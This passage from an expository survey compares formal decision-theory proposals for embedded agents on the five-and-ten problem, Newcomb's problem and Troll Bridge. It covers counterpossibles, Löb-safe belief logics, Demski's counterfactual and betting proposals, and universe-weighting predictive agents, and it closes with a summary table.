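With the right graph, the agent handles all three test problems correctly. The graph values the bills at 5 and 10, and it places the prediction in Newcomb's problem downstream of the agent's algorithm, but not the consistency of PA. Building the graph is difficult, partly because it requires finding every copy of the algorithm, however obscurely written. Soares and Fallenstein also ask how a change to one algorithm's node should affect the others. The effect on a program that calls A() is easy to work out. But another agent may base its decision on a rough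 model of A() without mentioning A(), and it isn't clear how that agent's node should change. Working that out requires knowing how changing one logical fact affects another, which is more or less what the graph was supposed to show.

Soares and Fallenstein's second formalization, the proof-based UDT that searches outcomes from best to worst, needs no graph, but it also lacks a sensible notion of change. Although explosion doesn't mislead it about itself, they find it troubling that the same method reaches wrong conclusions about other programs, such as the one that only returns Low.

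They also point out that some impossible suppositions seem quite clear. Suppose that P = NP, which means roughly that any problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Much of the encryption on the internet would then fail. That seems correct, and would still seem correct if somebody proved that P ≠ NP. Yet in classical logic the refuted supposition would then also imply that the encryption was safe.

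Philosophers disagree about whether counterpossibles, which are counterfactuals whose first half is impossible, can be false. Timothy Williamson defends the orthodox view that they are all true. On the standard account, a counterfactual is true if its second half holds in all the nearest possible worlds where its first half holds. A counterpossible meets this condition automatically because there are no such worlds. Williamson attributes the feeling that some counterpossibles are false to a rule of thumb that works well for ordinary conditionals, which is that anyone who accepts "if P, then Q" rejects "if P, then not Q".

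Matthias Jenny uses computability theory to argue that some counterpossibles are false. No program can decide which formulas of first-order logic are valid. It is true that if one could, another program could solve the halting problem, but false that if one could, another program could decide every statement of arithmetic. Computability theorists routinely distinguish these two claims, which they could not do if both were trivially true.

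Even if Williamson is right about the meaning of English sentences, that doesn't help an agent, which needs conditionals that aren't all true in order to rank its options. Jenny's example is more useful, partly because it is clear why it works. Computability theory replaces the impossible supposition with a program that has an oracle for validity. Such a program can solve the halting problem but can't decide all of arithmetic. The oracle is an input, like the X in U(X), and mathematicians agree about where it goes, but nobody has settled where the input goes for an agent inside a world program.

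### Changing the logic

Another proposal is to keep the "if" and weaken the logic around it. In a comment on Demski's 2021 post *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, a reader objected that the proof about the bridge supposes things that contradict each other, and suggested distrusting any proof that passes through an inconsistency. Demski answered that logic lets us suppose anything in order to see what follows. The commenter's rule would even exclude the usual proof that A implies not-not-A, which supposes A, then supposes not-A, and derives a contradiction. Demski said the nearest existing system was relevance logic, which restricts how premises may be used, but thought that even it would allow such suppositions.

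The commenter tried to show that the argument proves too much by replacing the explosion with "1 = 2", but Löb's theorem doesn't apply to that version. If PA proves that crossing implies 1 = 2, and the agent crosses, it follows at most that PA proves 1 = 2, not that 1 = 2 is true. The corresponding step does hold in the bridge problem, because the troll ensures that an agent who crosses gets −10 if PA is inconsistent.

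Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, removes one of the conditions behind Löb's theorem. The box now stands for what an agent believes or knows, instead of what PA proves. Four conditions give the theorem:

- There are sentences that refer to the agent's own belief in them.
- An agent that believes φ → ψ and believes φ also believes ψ.
- An agent that believes φ believes that it believes φ. (Logicians call this positive introspection, or axiom 4.)
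- The agent believes every theorem of the logic.

The most common logic of belief has the last three, plus an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction. Ahrenbach shows that this logic becomes inconsistent once self-reference is allowed. Since the logic proves that the agent doesn't believe a contradiction, it also proves "if I believe a contradiction, the contradiction is true", and the agent believes this theorem. By Löb's theorem, the agent then believes the contradiction, which the axiom rules out.

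The "Löb-safe" systems drop the third condition, positive introspection, and keep the others, so an agent can believe φ without being able to infer that it believes φ. They also drop the axiom that if an agent doesn't believe φ, it believes that it doesn't, because that axiom would bring positive introspection back. The stronger of the two systems instead has a weak axiom linking belief to knowledge, which says that if the agent believes φ, its beliefs don't rule out that it knows φ. Requiring the agent to believe that it knows φ would also restore positive introspection.

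"Löb-safe" only means that Löb's own derivation is blocked, and for knowledge that isn't enough. Both systems keep the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true, and the rule that it knows every theorem. Ahrenbach wants agents to be able to form self-referential sentences about knowledge as well as belief. Let κ be the sentence "I do not know κ":

1. If I know κ, then κ is true. (Knowledge is true.)
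2. So if I know κ, I don't know κ. (From what κ means.)
3. So I don't know κ.
4. So κ is true. (Again from what κ means.)
5. So I know κ. (Line 4 is a theorem, and the agent knows every theorem.)

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other, and no line uses positive introspection. Philosophers call this the knower paradox. This derivation doesn't work for belief because the systems don't assume that beliefs are true.

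Ahrenbach doesn't apply the systems to any of the three test problems. An agent that searches for proofs in PA can't adopt these systems, because PA proves □φ → □□φ. They could instead be tried on an agent that acts on its beliefs and believes only what it can derive from the logic of belief and the text of its world program.

In the five-and-ten problem, Demski and Garrabrant's agent then takes the five if and only if it believes that it will. With Löb's theorem, it must believe this. Without the theorem, it can consistently either believe that it will take the five and take it, or not believe this and take the ten. The logic doesn't prove the first option, so the agent takes the ten. In Newcomb's problem it loses nothing, because the two useful conditionals follow directly from the world program. Suppose the troll at the bridge checks whether the agent's beliefs are consistent. Their consistency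 is an axiom, so the agent can derive that crossing yields 10, and it crosses.

These results are good, but agents with these beliefs can't follow the proof that two FairBots cooperate, because it also uses Löb's theorem. Ahrenbach leaves open whether they would find another way to cooperate. The "if" itself is also unchanged, so an agent that learns in some other way that it won't take the ten, for example by being shown a trace of its own program, can still derive that the ten is worthless.

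### Counterfactuals that needn't obey proofs

Demski's own proposal, in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, starts from a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that an agent accepts although together they guarantee a loss. Demski claims to have one against any agent whose counterfactual expectations ("what would I get if I did this?") differ from its conditional ones ("what should I expect, given that I do this?"). Roughly, such an agent puts two prices on the same payoff, one when it bets on the result of an action and another when it decides whether to act, and a bookmaker can profit from the difference. If the argument is right, the two expectations should be equal, as evidential decision theory holds.

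Demski admits that Troll Bridge tells against this conclusion, since an agent that decides by conditional expectations refuses to cross.

Eisenstat had drawn the opposite conclusion from the example, that agents should use separate counterfactuals. Demski long rejected this because nobody could say which counterfactuals were correct, but later came to think that requiring an answer was asking too much. Probability theory specifies which combinations of beliefs about the weather are coherent, but not which of them to hold. A theory of counterfactuals might likewise set a few constraints and leave most counterfactuals to the agent.

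The most permissive version requires only that if the agent holds that B would bring about A, and B happens, then A happens. The agent always takes the action that looks best, without a chicken rule or random exploration. It experiments only when the information is worth the risk, so it won't press a button that destroys the world to see what happens. The proof about the bridge now fails at the step from "PA proves that crossing is bad" to "the agent doesn't cross", because the agent can still assign crossing a high counterfactual value despite the proof.

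So much freedom is a weakness elsewhere. The constraint says nothing about actions the agent doesn't take, so an agent that takes the five may go on believing that the ten would have paid nothing. Demski works through a similar failure in a repeated Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the small box and $10 or nothing in the big one. The agent's expectations are prices in a logical inductor, and two groups of traders disagree:

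- The "physical" traders hold the prediction fixed. One-boxing is worth 10 times the probability that the agent one-boxes, and two-boxing is worth 1 more.
- The "logical" traders say that one-boxing is worth 10 and two-boxing 1.

When everyone can foresee the agent's choice, the two groups agree about the action it takes, so the outcome gives the market no new information. Suppose instead that both choices are equally likely. The physical traders value one-boxing at 5 and two-boxing at 6. The agent takes one box and gets 10, as the logical traders predicted. The physical traders should lose money on this result, but bets on what two-boxing would have paid stay open. The physical traders now reason that the big box was full, so two-boxing would have paid 11. If they control most of the money, the price can stay near 11 forever, and the logical traders lose what they bet on two-boxing paying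 1. A commenter doubted that the physical traders could sustain this. Demski said it would be great if they couldn't, but had tried and failed to show it.

Demski therefore wants a stricter theory, in which counterfactual and conditional expectations agree in the real world but can come apart in a hypothetical one. At the bridge it would work like this:

1. Suppose the agent expects 10 from crossing, both counterfactually and conditionally.
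2. Now suppose, for the sake of the Löbian argument, that PA proves crossing yields −10. The conditional expectation falls to −10, but the counterfactual one doesn't have to.
3. So even under this supposition the agent may cross, and for a good reason. PA can't conclude that its logic has failed or that the bridge explodes.
4. The Löbian argument therefore fails, and PA has no proof that crossing yields −10. The conditional expectation never falls, and the two expectations remain equal.

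A troll could instead blow up the bridge whenever the two expectations differ. Demski replies that such a troll would punish any agent that doesn't decide as an evidential agent does, and evidential agents don't cross. No agent could then cross safely, so staying off the bridge wouldn't be a mistake.

Nobody has yet written down constraints that produce this agreement. One idea, which Demski admits "sounds like a huge hack", is a new kind of conditional bet. Normally, a bet on A given B combines a bet on "A and B" with a hedge that returns the stake if B is false. As soon as someone proves B → A, "B and not A" becomes worthless, and the price of A given B goes to 1. Demski would sell the two parts only as a single contract, whose price doesn't react to the proof. Traders could still bet that crossing leads to an explosion, but they would profit only if the agent crossed and the bridge exploded,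 which it doesn't. Because the contract refunds bets on actions the agent doesn't take, the physical traders in Newcomb's problem would lose their advantage. The idea still seems to need a chicken rule, and it gives up the usual definition of conditional probability as a ratio.

In the strongest objection in the comments, the agent's counterfactuals come from some system X instead of PA, and the troll blows up the bridge if X is inconsistent. If X resembles PA, the original argument works inside X, and X proves that crossing yields −10. Demski answered that X can be too weak for this, since counterfactuals about logical impossibilities may have to violate logic anyway. The commenter still objected that if X avoids the argument, it must lack some inference that PA allows, and anyone who knew which one could build a single logic without it and would not need two layers.

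Demski was suspicious of the step from "A and B can't both be true" to "A would certainly be false if B were true". The commenter replied that the argument inside X never takes that step, because it uses X's own counterfactuals throughout. Demski also agreed that a system that starts without any logic might learn to trust something like PA and then still fail at the bridge. The commenter took this to mean that the outcome depends entirely on the agent's starting beliefs. An agent that initially expects 10 from crossing will cross and confirm its belief, but one that initially expects −10 can stay away just as consistently.

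Demski answers that a lasting gap between the agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations would be worth investigating. A patient agent that doesn't fear disaster would occasionally cross to test it, and the expectations would converge. This covers the agent that expects 10 counterfactually and −10 conditionally, but it doesn't obviously help one that expects −10 both ways, because that agent has no gap to investigate.

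Other commenters questioned the betting argument. One asked why an agent should care about losing to a bookmaker if its environment contains no such bets. Demski conceded this weakness, but found that such arguments tend to lead to properties that are attractive for other reasons. The proposal contains a fairly good argument that an agent can cross the bridge without being incoherent, but much less about how the agent would come to hold the right counterfactuals.

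### Treating an action as evidence about the universe

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, stay with conditional expectations but change what the agent is uncertain about. Their agent, built for settings in which several learning agents must predict one another, considers many possible "universes". A universe is a complete description of how both the agent and its environment behave, including any other agents. Let w(λ) be the probability that the agent gives to universe λ. Its prediction of an observation e after an action a is then:

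ρ(e | a) = Σ w(λ | a) · λ(e | a)

The sum runs over all universes, and w(λ | a) is the probability of λ after the agent has learned that it takes a. A deterministic universe settles what the agent does, so supposing a different action excludes every universe in which the agent doesn't take it. The agent considers which of the remaining universes it would be living in, and picks the action that is evidence for the best ones. It doesn't need to consider what its own program would do if it broke the laws of logic. Meulemans and colleagues describe such agents as acting "as if their actions decide which universe they live in". A causal version would update w only on observations, not on the action.

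The formula is undefined if ρ gives the action probability zero, because it then divides zero by zero. For their basic agent, Meulemans and colleagues therefore assume a "grain of uncertainty": no finite history has probability zero. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to satisfy this assumption.

They illustrate the agent's reasoning with a single Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, using the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. An agent that recognizes the copy expects it to make the same choice, and so cooperates. For example, if the agent assigns 90% probability to a universe where both cooperate, 9% to one where both defect, and 1% to one where each acts at random, its expected payoff is about 1.99 for cooperating and 1.05 for defecting.

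Moving the 9% to the universe where both cooperate, which brings it to 99%, makes the agent defect. The only universe left in which the agent defects is the random one, where its copy cooperates half the time, so defecting is now worth exactly 2 and cooperating slightly less. The random universe makes the conditional well defined, but the universe where both defect is needed to make it sensible. A prior that favours simple descriptions would presumably include that universe, since it is about as simple as the one where both cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that, under their universal version of such a prior, an agent's beliefs about itself and its environment are always linked.

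Without such a link, the agent behaves like one that treats its own policy as separate from the world. Classical game theorists make the same separation when they calculate what a player would gain by deviating while everyone else's policy stays fixed. Meulemans and colleagues note that this calculation needs some assumption about the other players' policies. They replace the classical assumption with each agent's own beliefs about how its behaviour and other agents' behaviour are related. They prove that their agents approach an equilibrium in which each acts optimally given those beliefs, provided that the true universe is among those the agents consider.

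Newcomb's problem works like the game against a copy, if the prior links the prediction to the choice. The agent is less certain to choose correctly in the five-and-ten problem. The convergence theorem guarantees good predictions only along the history that actually happens, and an agent that always takes the five never sees what taking the ten would have brought. If most of the universes in which it takes the ten are strange ones where it gets nothing, it can keep taking the five.

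Troll Bridge doesn't apply directly, because the agent weighs universes and doesn't have to respect proofs in Peano arithmetic. The agent may still refuse to cross because it thinks it crosses only in universes where its reasoning has failed. But that refusal depends on the agent's prior, so by Demski's standard the case isn't a real Troll Bridge.

The table compares the proposals on the three problems. An asterisk marks a result derived from a proposal's definition. The other entries come from published discussions of that proposal.

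| What replaces the "if" | Five-and-ten | Newcomb's problem | Troll Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed choice in the agent's place | Takes 10* | One box if every copy has a label, otherwise both* | Proves no explosion; crosses if it can assume PA is consistent* |
| A change to the algorithm's node in a graph | Takes 10* | One box, given the right graph* | Crosses, given the right graph |
| Löb-safe belief | Takes 10* | One box* | Crosses, if the troll tests the agent's beliefs* |
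| Permissive counterfactuals | May keep taking 5* | May keep taking both boxes | Can cross |
| Stricter counterfactuals or inseparable bets (not yet constructed) | Should learn to take 10 | Should learn to take one box | Should cross |
| Evidence about the universe | Depends on the prior* | One box, if the prior links choice and prediction* | Depends on the prior* |
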